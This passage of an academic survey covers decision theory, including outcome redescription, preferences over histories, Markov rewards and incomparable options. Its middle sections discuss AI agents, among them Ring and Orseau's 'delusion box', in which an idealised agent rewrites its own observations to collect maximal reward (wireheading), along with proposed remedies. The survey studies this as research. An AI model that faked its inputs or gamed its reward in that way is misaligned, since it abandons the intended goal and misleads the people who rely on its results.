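James Dreier, who finds Humeanism attractive, offered a similar criterion in *Rational preference* (1996). We ask Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home without any cowardice, even though nobody could offer him that choice. If he prefers home, his preferences are transitive. If he doesn't, or if he had never noticed the cycle, splitting "home" does not help him. Transitivity therefore still rules out some preferences, without any restriction on what Maurice may care about.

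Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that the test can be applied to the wrong outcome. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city, but she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. Nothing suggests that she would prefer any sort of home to mountaineering, so she fails Maurice's test, although her reasons seem as good as his. The natural repair is to split "Rome" instead of "home" and ask about her preferences between the resulting outcomes. But an agent may then have to make a great many imaginary comparisons to show that she is rational.

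Filipović objects that Herb might well prefer Fiat, offered beside Renault, to Volkswagen, and if he has all the other imaginary preferences he needs, Dreier must call him rational. A Humean can answer part of this objection, because Hume required preferences about means to fit preferences about ends. If Herb cares only about returns, and Fiat shares yield the same return whatever else is on offer, then his preference between the two Fiat outcomes breaks that requirement. If he cares for its own sake about what Fiat is offered beside, his taste is odd, but a Humean should tolerate it. Dreier still has no test based on choices, because Herb's actual choices look the same in both cases.

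Mamou answers that decision theory assumes from the start that the description contains everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory must determine whether a description is legitimate. This prevents Herb from rewriting his outcomes after someone points out the cycle. But as Filipović notes, it doesn't prevent him from describing every share in terms of its rivals from the start.

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects all non-trivial limits on redescription. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but an agent prefers x and would pay to get it. Under Broome's principle, x and y are the same outcome, so her utility function must give them the same value, and she violates expected utility theory by paying for x. Schwarz objects that she does exactly what she should, given what she wants, and that if anything is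 irrational, it is her desire.

Schwarz accepts that any behaviour then fits the theory, including behaviour over time, because we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way. He thinks much of the dispute is verbal. Economists want to derive laws of demand, so they define utility over material goods and assume that people maximise it. Philosophers want a general account of how to act on one's goals and beliefs, so their utility function has to cover everything the agent ultimately cares about, including fairness, safety and regret. On this view, there is no reason to treat the economists' outcomes as the default and say that everyone else is "redescribing" them.

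This seems right about the general account, which still tells an agent what to do once we have specified her goals and beliefs. But someone who adopts this account can't treat the fit between a person's choices and the axioms as a discovery about her.

### Redescription in three cases

Baccelli and Mongin take a more practical approach and ask whether a redescription still works once someone has developed it into a proper theory. They look for three common defects. A redescription may cover some outcomes but not others that need the same treatment, ignore existing theories of the feelings it mentions, or save the axiom only by ensuring that it never applies.

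Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. For example, a guest takes the middle-sized piece of cake when there are three, but takes the smallest when the largest is gone. In another example, someone accepts an invitation to tea rather than stay away, but stays away when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. In each case, adding or removing an option reverses the person's choice between the other two, so no single ranking of the options could produce both choices.

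The guest is following a rule of politeness, never to take the largest piece, while the invitation to take cocaine reveals something about the host. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura's theory of choice under norms accounts for the cake example. We first remove whatever the norm forbids from each menu and then apply the usual consistency condition to what is left. When only the two smaller pieces are on offer, the norm forbids the middle-sized one, so the condition no longer requires the guest to take it.

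Bossert treats the tea example as a case of uncertainty. An invitation to tea alone might lead to tea in a house with cocaine or in one without. Once the host mentions cocaine, only tea in a house with cocaine remains possible, so "tea" is a different option on the second menu. Baccelli and Mongin think both theories improve on merely relabelling the options. But in both, the consistency condition holds only because its "if" clause is false, which they count as a partial success.

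**Allais.** The paradox is easier to follow if an urn of 100 numbered balls decides the prizes, again in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 0 |

People usually take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second, which violates the sure-thing principle because the two choices differ only in the last column. The defence from regret is that getting nothing on ball 11 is worse in the first choice, where the agent has given up a guaranteed 100. On this view, "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" are different outcomes, so the principle doesn't apply.

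But the defence includes regret only on ball 11. In both choices, someone who plays safe and then sees ball 7 will regret missing 500. Standard theories of regret compare the two options ball by ball. Balls 1 to 11 have the same prizes in both choices, and within each choice the two options give the same prize on every other ball, so the possible regrets are identical. If the same draw determines the prize for both options, a regretful agent who plays safe in the first choice will also play safe in the second. The axiom still holds, but the theory does not produce the choices it was supposed to explain.

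Disappointment instead compares a prize with what the same option might have paid on other balls. The risky option pays 139 on average in the first choice and 50 in the second, so getting nothing is more disappointing in the first. Baccelli and Mongin derive Allais's choices from this by judging each option by its worst result. That step is mistaken, because the safe option in the second choice pays only 11 on average, so its worst result is less disappointing than the risky option's. Weighting the results by their probabilities does give Allais's choices, if missing 139 is disappointing enough compared with missing smaller sums.

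But the value of a prize on one ball then depends on the prizes on other balls, which the sure-thing principle excludes. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription fails here, because a theory of regret satisfies the principle but can't explain the choices, while a theory of disappointment explains the choices but violates the principle. One could include the disappointment in the outcome, but Savage's agent would then have to rank a constant act that yields "nothing, after nearly winning" in every state. That act is impossible because no state would contain a prize to nearly win.

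**Ellsberg.** Baccelli and Mongin use a small version of Ellsberg's urn, with one red ball and two others that are each black or yellow. Here they redescribe the states by treating the colours of the balls and the draw as separate uncertainties. In theories of second-order expected utility, a bet's value is found by calculating its expected utility for each possible urn, transforming the results with a curve, and then averaging them. In the table below, the curve is a square root, a win has utility 1 and a loss 0, and each unknown ball is equally likely to be black or yellow.

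| Bet | Chance of winning if both are black | If one is black | If neither is black | Average chance | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.49 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.82 |

Under ordinary expected utility, the agent would be indifferent between the bets in each pair. The curve lowers the value of bets whose chances vary from one urn to another, so she prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as most people do. The sure-thing principle holds for each uncertainty separately but not for the two together. Of the three cases, this comes closest to passing Baccelli and Mongin's test. It gives only limited support to redescribing outcomes, though, because it changes the states and the decision rule while the outcomes are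 still sums of money.

Schwarz is not persuaded by the test. He considers models built around regret or politeness too restrictive for a general theory, because each allows only certain goals. But a modeller who wants to predict choices needs such restrictions.

### Keeping outcomes coarse

Filipović opposes dividing outcomes more finely to preserve axioms. He proposes to identify outcomes with things that people can choose, exchange and end up with, regardless of what else was on offer. Staying at home is then a single outcome for Maurice, however he feels about it. An outcome's history may still count, since $100 that a person stole differs from $100 that she was given, whatever the alternatives were.

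Maurice's preferences are now intransitive again, and Filipović accepts that they may be rational. He no longer holds that transitivity binds every rational agent in every situation. It may apply in some domains but not in others, such as those where different considerations matter in different comparisons. In such a domain, Maurice might take the first acceptable option, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. Baumann (2022) argues differently in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* but also concludes that transitivity constrains rational preference only in some cases.

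Filipović argues that Broome's remedy also relies on domains, because whether a refusal is cowardly, and whether that matters, depends on the setting, and so any list of justifiers does too. He also points out that finer outcomes do not protect Maurice from a trader who deals in the coarse ones. Maurice would pay to exchange mountaineering for Rome, pay again to exchange Rome for home, and, when the trader offered mountaineering again, pay to take it rather than be a coward.

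Under the proposal, transitivity rules out some sets of preferences, because the same coarse outcomes appear in more than one comparison. Filipović calls the proposal a brief draft, and it leaves the boundaries of the domains open. This gap is serious, because if we can exempt a domain whenever we find a reasonable-looking cycle in it, the emptiness problem returns in another form.

### What to state in advance

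Both kinds of emptiness come from adjusting the model after seeing the choices. For an axiom to remain testable, a modeller should therefore state the following beforehand:

- which features can make two outcomes different, and whether rejected options and feelings about them are among those features
- what evidence, apart from the choices under test, shows that the agent cares about these features
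- which outcomes will count as the same when they appear in different comparisons
- which kinds of decision the axiom covers.

The evidence could come from asking the agent. Baccelli and Mongin think this can work for Sen's examples, where people know why they left the larger piece of cake. But they doubt that someone facing Allais's choices could say whether she distinguishes one zero payoff from another.

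Suppose our chooser takes law at ordinary pay (L) over music (C), but takes music over law at the higher salary (L+) because she doesn't want to choose a career for the money. She still prefers L+ to L, so her preferences form a cycle. If the modeller said beforehand that only the career and the salary count, she has violated transitivity. If he said that turning down extra money also counts, C becomes two different outcomes and there is no cycle. But he is then committed to the claim, which could be false, that she thinks a life in music is better when she has given up the higher salary for it. If he splits C only after seeing what she chose, he has not tested transitivity.

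## Ranking states, whole histories or only what is observed

A modeller who has said which features count must also say what an outcome covers. It can cover a moment or a long stretch of time, and it can include everything that happens or only what the agent observes. These choices matter most when an agent acts repeatedly, so much of the work on them comes from people who study artificial agents.

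### Moments and histories

Suppose a traveller in city A pays $50 to go to B, then $50 to go on to C, and then $50 to return to A. If outcomes are momentary states, such as being in a certain city with a certain amount of money, she is back where she started with $150 less, and her preferences among the cities form a cycle. If outcomes are histories, which are full sequences of states or of observations and actions, she may have preferred a round trip to staying at home with the $150, as people on holiday usually do. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, illustrates this with an imagined airline that boasts of having exploited such a passenger, who isn't worried.

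Some ordinary goals only make sense as preferences over histories. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment doesn't determine whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers can disappear or be forged. A clarinettist who wants to play a whole concerto would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest.

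Ranking momentary states rules out the traveller's round trip only if the modeller leaves details such as her age and memories out of the state. When she returns to A, she is older and remembers B and C. If her state includes these details, she has not returned to any earlier state, so there is no cycle.

### A utility function for every policy

Histories allow far more than holidays. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history so far. Take any policy that doesn't randomise, however pointless, and define a utility function over histories as follows:

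u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy prescribes at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy gets the maximum utility of 1 whatever the environment does. An agent with a 10% chance of ever departing from the policy has an expected utility of 0.9. So the policy is optimal, and any other optimal policy produces the same actions in practice. The agent's preferences over lotteries also satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

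AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* applies this to a creature that just twitches on the ground. It also recounts an argument that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, based on the same observation, which others had made before him. Shah argued that the axioms alone do not show that an intelligent machine will pursue goals in any ordinary sense. The construction does for behaviour over time what Broome's labelling of options did for single choices. The axioms still restrict how the creature ranks lotteries over histories, but an observer who sees only one history learns nothing about most of those rankings.

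One reply is to make outcomes coarser by counting two histories as the same outcome if they differ only in ways that nobody is likely to care about. Two random sequences of twitches would then be the same outcome, and no utility function could favour one over the other. But an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes may still do anything, so this reply also needs a limit on indifference.

Another reply appeals to simplicity. A function that lists the right action for every history is as long as the policy itself, while "be in C as often as possible" is short and predicts behaviour in many settings. No physical agent could store an unrelated response to every possible history. Training a machine by scoring its results will also tend to remove habits such as going round in wasteful circles. These are good reasons to expect some behaviours more than others, but they depend on how people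 build and select agents much more than on the axioms. Simplicity also doesn't rule out all pointless behaviour, since "always twitch to the left" is a short rule.

We could also limit how a history's value may depend on its parts. For example, we could require anyone who prefers an hour in state A to an hour in state B to also prefer two hours in A to two hours in B. This excludes most functions that merely restate a policy, but it also excludes someone who enjoys A briefly and then gets bored.

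Shah's point therefore seems correct. The replies are best understood as extra assumptions about particular agents, which may well be true but need their own evidence.

### Utility as a sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, uses a much narrower class of preferences over histories. After each step the agent receives a number, its reward, and it learns to maximise the expected total. Usually the reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal amounts to maximising such a total.

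Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences make this true. Their agent ranks lotteries over finite histories, and each step of a history consists of an observation and an action. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms already give a utility function u over histories. One could then call the change in u at each step a reward, but this reward might depend on everything that had happened before. For a Markov reward, they add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when we put the same step t in front of two lotteries, A and B. In terms of utility, it requires

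u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. Although this equation uses utilities, the axiom itself mentions only preferences. If γ(t) = 1, for example, it requires the agent to be indifferent between an even chance of "t, then A" or B and an even chance of "t, then B" or A.

The sum of rewards follows quickly. Let B be the empty history and give it utility 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. The equation becomes

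u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A).

Applying it again to each remaining step gives a history the utility r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …. If γ is always 1, this is the sum of the rewards. If γ is a constant below 1, later rewards count for less. If γ = 0 at some step, rewards after that step don't count. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy the five axioms, one of which is completeness.

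The new axiom is restrictive. Suppose our chooser will work for two years, in law or music each year, and cares most about not switching. After a year of law she prefers law to music, and after a year of music she prefers music to law. Because γ is never negative, an earlier step can weaken or remove a preference about what follows but can't reverse it, so her preferences violate the axiom. They would satisfy it if each year's observation included her job in the previous year, since the reward for a step could then depend on whether she had switched.

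Independence can also fail, for example when a designer wants a driverless taxi to earn as much as possible while keeping its average safety score at zero or above.

| Option | Earnings | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 10 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 3 |
| even chance of A or C | 2.5 | 2 |
| even chance of B or C | 5 | 1 |

The designer prefers A to B, because B is too dangerous, but prefers the mixture of B and C to the mixture of A and C. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints on averages can violate independence and continuity in this way, so no reward expresses those goals. A designer who gave every dangerous journey a very low utility would not face this problem.

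### Goals that no reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) started from the behaviour a designer wants from a learning agent. The designer might specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of histories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The earlier example of two years of work shows the difficulty. Suppose the only information available each year is which year it is, and Alice accepts "law both years" and "music both years" but neither way of switching. The combined rewards of the two acceptable plans equal those of the two unacceptable ones, because each pair contains the same four rewards, one for each job in each year. So if the acceptable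 plans tie for the best total, the unacceptable ones must tie with them.

A reward also cannot make one policy better than another if they differ only in a situation the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues do not count this against the reward hypothesis, because both policies produce the same history and, on their view, a goal is a preference about histories. Someone who cares what an agent would have done in an emergency that never happens will find this view of goals too narrow.

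Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all cases, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found efficient algorithms that construct a reward when one exists and report when none does. Their proof gives counterexamples but no general test for which tasks fail. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three classes of task, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

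These limits are a weaker answer to Shah than they may seem. If a policy depends only on the latest observation, we can again make it optimal by giving a reward of 0 for each step that follows it and −1 for each step that does not. The limits also still allow the round trip, since an agent that gets a reward of 2 for every journey and loses 1 for every fare will travel from A to B to C for ever. Markov rewards mainly exclude goals that depend on memory, such as our chooser's wish not to switch.

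### What happens and what the agent sees

Suppose our chooser becomes a clarinettist and wants audiences to enjoy her playing. In one world they do. In another, a relative secretly pays people to fill the hall and applaud, and she never finds out.

| | Real enthusiasm | Paid applause |
|---|---|---|
| What she sees and hears | a full hall applauding | a full hall applauding |
| Utility if she ranks only observations | 1 | 1 |
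| Utility if she ranks states of the world | 1 | 0 |

If she ranks only her observations, she is indifferent between these worlds. She would pay nothing to avoid the second, and would prefer it to the first if the paid audience clapped a little louder. If she ranks states of the world, she may care a great deal which world she is in, although no experience of hers will ever reveal the difference. Her preference would then show in her choices beforehand, because she would refuse the arrangement if it were offered to her in advance.

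An agent that ranks only what it observes can check whether it has got what it wants, and so can anyone with a record of its inputs. Its ranking also still applies when theories change, because new physics doesn't alter which sequences of inputs are possible. But de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, finds this approach unsatisfactory for machines, because the people who build a machine want it to change its surroundings, and its inputs are only a proxy for those changes.

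Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* examines how badly the proxy can fail. In the paper, idealised agents have access to a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its inputs before receiving them. One of these agents maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. With the box, it can give itself a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box if the box exists. Using the box is then worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is about 67% if r is 0.5.

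An agent whose goal is defined by its observations uses the box to produce the observations that meet the goal. An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because the box gives it no information about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not claim to have fully proved all of them.

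Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a remedy. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and then calculates utility from the states in the model. Hibbard's illustration is his dogs. They are out of sight, but he infers that they are resting in the kitchen, and he values their being well more than any sight of them. Since the agent can't observe the hidden states directly, it averages over them:

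u(h) = P(z₁ | h) u(h, z₁) + P(z₂ | h) u(h, z₂) + …,

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the possible hidden states and h is the history of observations and actions. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that the dogs are well and gives that state a utility of 1 and the alternative 0. Its utility is 0.9. If it programs a delusion box to show happy dogs, the history includes that action, so the picture is no evidence and the utility stays at 0.9. The agent also loses the information it needs to look after them. So it has a reason to leave the box alone, although its utility is still calculated from nothing more than its own history.

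Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples but no general proof. The approach also requires the designer to describe in advance what the agent should care about, perhaps with words or pictures. The agent must then find something in its learned model that fits the description, and it may find nothing or the wrong thing. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the model has to be accurate, but argues that an agent with a bad model, which might try to dry its hair with a pistol, has simpler problems.

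### When the agent's model changes

An agent that cares about the states in its model has a problem if it replaces the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is a machine that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. When it adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, its utility function no longer applies to anything it believes exists.

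He translates each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, then uses the old utilities. He looks for translations in both directions that make the two models' predictions about the effects of actions and about observations match as closely as possible.

He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent at first thinks the corridor has four cells, then discovers that it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. The best translation his program found was roughly as follows.

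| New cell | Corresponding old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with a probability of about one half |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right-hand end gets utility 1 and every other cell gets 0, which is surely what the agent should want. A goal in the middle is harder to translate. If the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 2, the same translation would give new cell 2 a utility of 1 and new cell 3 about 0.5. That may be a sensible compromise, but if the old goal was to stand one step from the left end, new cell 3 should get 0. We can't tell from the structure of the two models why the agent wanted to stand in old cell 2. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

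### Small worlds

People face a similar difficulty even when their theories stay the same, because nobody can list everything that matters. Savage restricted his theory to "small worlds", where a person can consider in advance every piece of information she might receive and adjust her judgements until they fit together. A small world is a coarse version of the "grand world". Each small-world state covers many grand-world states, and an outcome such as "a law career" covers many different lives.

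Coarse outcomes can distort the probabilities that Savage's method derives, as in Aumann's case of the dangerous operation. Suppose our chooser thinks that the probability of a recession is one half, and that every career is worth half as much to her in a recession. If a law career is worth 10 to her in good times, a bet that gives her one only if there is no recession is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and a bet that gives her one only in a recession is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. If the model records both prizes simply as "a law career", the method derives a probability of one third for a recession, because she values the first bet twice as much as the second.

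The modeller cannot detect the error from her choices. All prizes lose value in the same proportion, so she ranks them in the same order in both states, and her bets are the same as those of someone who really thought a recession had a probability of one third. Describing the prizes more finely would remove the error, but the modeller would then have to know how fine a description is enough.

### Events without complete worlds

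One response is to give up the idea of a complete description. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, and its utility function assigns a number to each configuration using a procedure a computer could carry out.

Demski prefers to start from events that the agent can think about, such as "the room is warm". The agent must be able to combine events with "and", "or" and "not", but no event has to describe the world completely. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory already permits this, because it assigns desirability to propositions directly. Events about tables are then as basic as events about quarks, and an agent can value warm rooms without defining them in terms of particles.

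He also argues that the reductive view excludes some simple preferences because no program can compute them. Suppose you get 10 for pressing a button on any day you like, and −10 if you never press it. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with 0 for each day without a press and 1 for the day of the press. A program that reads the string can output 10 when it finds a 1. But if you never press the button, the program reads zeros for ever and never outputs −10, because a 1 could always appear later.

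An agent that evaluates events needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing it, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Its expected utility is then 0. After three days without a press, the probability of a later press has fallen to 1/9, and the expected utility is 10 × 1/9 − 10 × 8/9, or about −7.8. The agent can calculate these values, although no program could calculate the utility of every whole world. As Demski notes, an agent with these beliefs would press the button at once.

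A reviewer whose comments were published alongside Demski's essay accepts that a changing picture of the world is a real problem, but finds only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how the agent revises their desirability. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs utilities that a computer can't calculate, and shows that evaluating events does not always help. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses the button on day n exactly if the program halts after n steps. We can simulate this process day by day, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can calculate to arbitrary precision.

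Demski later wrote that he had combined three separate points into one contrast for illustration. The points were that beliefs can be about events without worlds, that utilities can too, and that utilities no program can calculate seem less strange once we stop thinking of them as functions of whole worlds. The reviewer's example bears only on computation, so it doesn't affect the first two points.

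### Gaining new concepts

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, keeps Savage's acts but lets the agent's concepts change. An agent may overlook a possibility entirely, like a planner who chooses a site for a nuclear power plant without thinking of tsunamis, or it may consider a tsunami without distinguishing the directions it could come from. Each context has its own sets of outcomes and states, and the agent ranks the acts it can describe with them.

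Six axioms modelled on Savage's hold exactly when the agent maximises expected utility in every context and revises its numbers by three rules:

- The utilities of outcomes that the agent keeps may change only by a change of scale, meaning multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant.
- The probabilities of events that it keeps stay in the same proportions.
- Enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, have the same probability under every description.

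Suppose the planner gives calm weather a probability of 0.6 and storms 0.4, and then thinks of tsunamis. If tsunamis get 0.1, the others must become 0.54 and 0.36. Utilities rescale in the same way. The chooser gave music a utility of 1, law 0.7 and debt 0. If she learns of a career that she considers twice as far above debt as music is, and gives it a utility of 1, the old values become 0.5, 0.35 and 0. The rules don't determine how probable tsunamis are or how good the new career is.

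The theorem also reduces what the agent has to rank. Savage's axioms require infinitely many states, while Dietrich's agent can have finitely many at any one time, provided it could divide them further by thinking about more coin tosses. Preferences must still be complete within each context, but they need not cover outcomes the agent has never thought of.

If Dietrich's agent conceives of two acts in the same way in two contexts, it ranks them the same way in both. It can still reverse its choice between the same two real options when it describes them differently. In one of his examples, someone considers a war between two countries likely. She then divides it into an attack by one country and an attack by the other, finds each unlikely, and concludes that war is unlikely. The rule about proportions allows this because "war" as a single state and "war" as a pair of states are different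 concepts. A stricter rule could require the two concepts to have the same probability, but Dietrich doubts that people who lack the finer concepts could follow it.

The rules therefore give little guidance when an agent's concepts change completely, as they do for de Blanc's temperature-controlling machine. Suppose a student has only ever thought of careers as "success" or "failure", and now thinks about income, independence and craft instead. She has kept none of her old outcomes, so Dietrich's rule for utilities places no constraint on the utilities she assigns to her new ones.

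## Recognising and representing options that are not ranked

Dietrich's agent may never have thought of some outcomes, but it still has to rank every pair of acts it can currently describe. Our chooser fully understands both careers and still doesn't rank them. To allow for this, a modeller needs a way to tell a preferential gap from a tie, and something other than a single utility function to calculate with.

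### The small-improvement test

Suppose our chooser prefers neither law (L) nor music (C) to the other. To test whether they are tied, we improve law slightly, which decision theorists call sweetening it. She strictly prefers the sweetened option, L+, to L. If L and C were tied, she would weakly prefer L+ to L and L to C, and so by transitivity L+ to C. She could not also weakly prefer C to L+, because she would then weakly prefer L to L+, contradicting her strict preference for L+. She would therefore strictly prefer L+ to C. If she doesn't, L and C are not tied, and since she prefers neither to the other, she has a gap in her preferences.

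In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) traces this argument to Ronald de Sousa, who stated it in 1974 in terms of preference and indifference. Raz later applied it to rational judgements about value, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied it to conflicting moral requirements.

The improvement can also be a change in probability rather than money. *Money-Pump Arguments* recounts Robert Aumann's example of someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, but prefers the gamble if coffee is unlikely. There may be a range of probabilities over which she doesn't rank the two, rather than an exact probability at which they are tied and her preference switches. Within that range, making coffee slightly less likely improves the gamble but still leaves the two unranked.

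The test relies on transitivity, so it can go wrong when someone can't notice small differences between options. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Three lumps are better to her than one but no better than two, so the test would imply a gap between one lump and two, even though she considers them equally good. Anyone who thinks that indifference can reasonably be intransitive may therefore still describe the two careers as tied.

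The improvement also has to be small, because a large enough salary might make our chooser prefer law even if she ranks neither L nor L+ against C. Some gaps could close with any improvement, however small. Gustafsson treats such a pair as tied, because the difference between this kind of gap and a tie would have no practical effect. He also assumes that gaps are symmetrical. If our chooser is so perplexed that a slightly worse law career still doesn't rank below music, then a slightly worse music career should not rank below law.

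### Gaps and ignorance

Donald Regan objected to Raz that we may simply not know how such options compare. On this view, one of two careers is better or they are equally good, but they differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which. Chang begins her reply with a case about taste. You taste a pungent coffee and a fragrant jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. Ignorance is an implausible explanation here, because you know everything relevant about how the drinks taste to you.

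Chang extends the reply to cases where people have no such authority. A philosophy department compares two candidates, Aye and Bea, by the talent shown in their writings. The committee members read everything, consult experts and argue at length, and conclude that neither has shown more talent. They think they have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one candidate is ahead. Anyone who says they must be wrong needs to explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly.

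Chang also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on judging any particular pair. Adding enough dollars to a law career makes it better than a music career, and subtracting enough makes it worse. If a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one, then some law career in between is neither better nor worse than the music career. The two can't be equally good either, because then adding fifty cents would make law better and removing fifty cents would make it worse, and those two law careers would differ by only a dollar. The weak point is the premise about a single dollar, which resembles the premise that losing one hair never makes a man bald. Applying that premise repeatedly leads to absurd conclusions. Chang denies that her argument is of this kind, but has to defend that claim separately.

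The objection from ignorance is weaker when applied to preferences. Our chooser could be certain that one of the careers is better without knowing which, and still have no preference between them. If preferences are judgements, she has a gap in her preferences as long as she withholds judgement, whether or not one career is in fact better. A sceptic would have to say that the chooser already ranks the careers but is unaware of it.

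### Where gaps come from

Whether someone who hasn't finished deliberating has a gap in her preferences depends on what preferences are. If they are judgements already made, she has a gap until she makes up her mind. Gustafsson suggests instead that to have a preference between two options is to be disposed to rank them in a certain way if one compared them. Just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum, someone choosing a career could then have complete preferences without having considered every pair of careers. Her unfinished deliberation would be a gap only if finishing it would not produce a ranking.

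Other gaps in a ranking come from imprecise beliefs. Our chooser might rank C above L and still not rank applying to a conservatoire against applying to law school, because she can't say how likely she is to succeed as a musician. Better information could close this gap, but it would not help if she already knew exactly what each career would be like and still could not weigh security against artistic satisfaction.

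Conflicting values of this sort are also common in groups. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, mentions public policies that some people prefer and others oppose, and a buyer who compares cars by price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. He also mentions an analyst who has learned only some of a person's preferences, but in that case the person may still rank every option.

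Chang thinks two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation, which most philosophers don't recognise, being on a par. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and that the small-improvement test shows they are not equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi. Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. If a small change in one respect can't make comparable people incomparable, we can go back up the series and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Since neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, they must be related in a fourth way.

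This argument also repeats a small step many times, so it is open to the same suspicion as the argument about dollars. Even if it succeeds, weak preference can't distinguish careers that are on a par from careers that are incomparable, because in both cases neither career is at least as good as the other. Both cases therefore count as gaps in the terminology used here. Chang concludes that standard decision theory describes people's attitudes too crudely, and a modeller who agrees would have to add another relation to it.

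### Incomplete or indeterminate

On another reading of the example, the chooser's preferences are complete but indeterminate. The chooser may weakly prefer one career to the other even though there is no fact about which one, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald, although he is either bald or not. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, calls incompleteness and indeterminacy the two standard interpretations of the law and clarinet example, and argues that a well-known argument for transitivity works only on the indeterminacy interpretation.

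Two utility functions make the difference clearer. Suppose the first reflects our chooser's concern for security and the second her love of music.

| | L | L+ | C | C+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 10 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| u₂ | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

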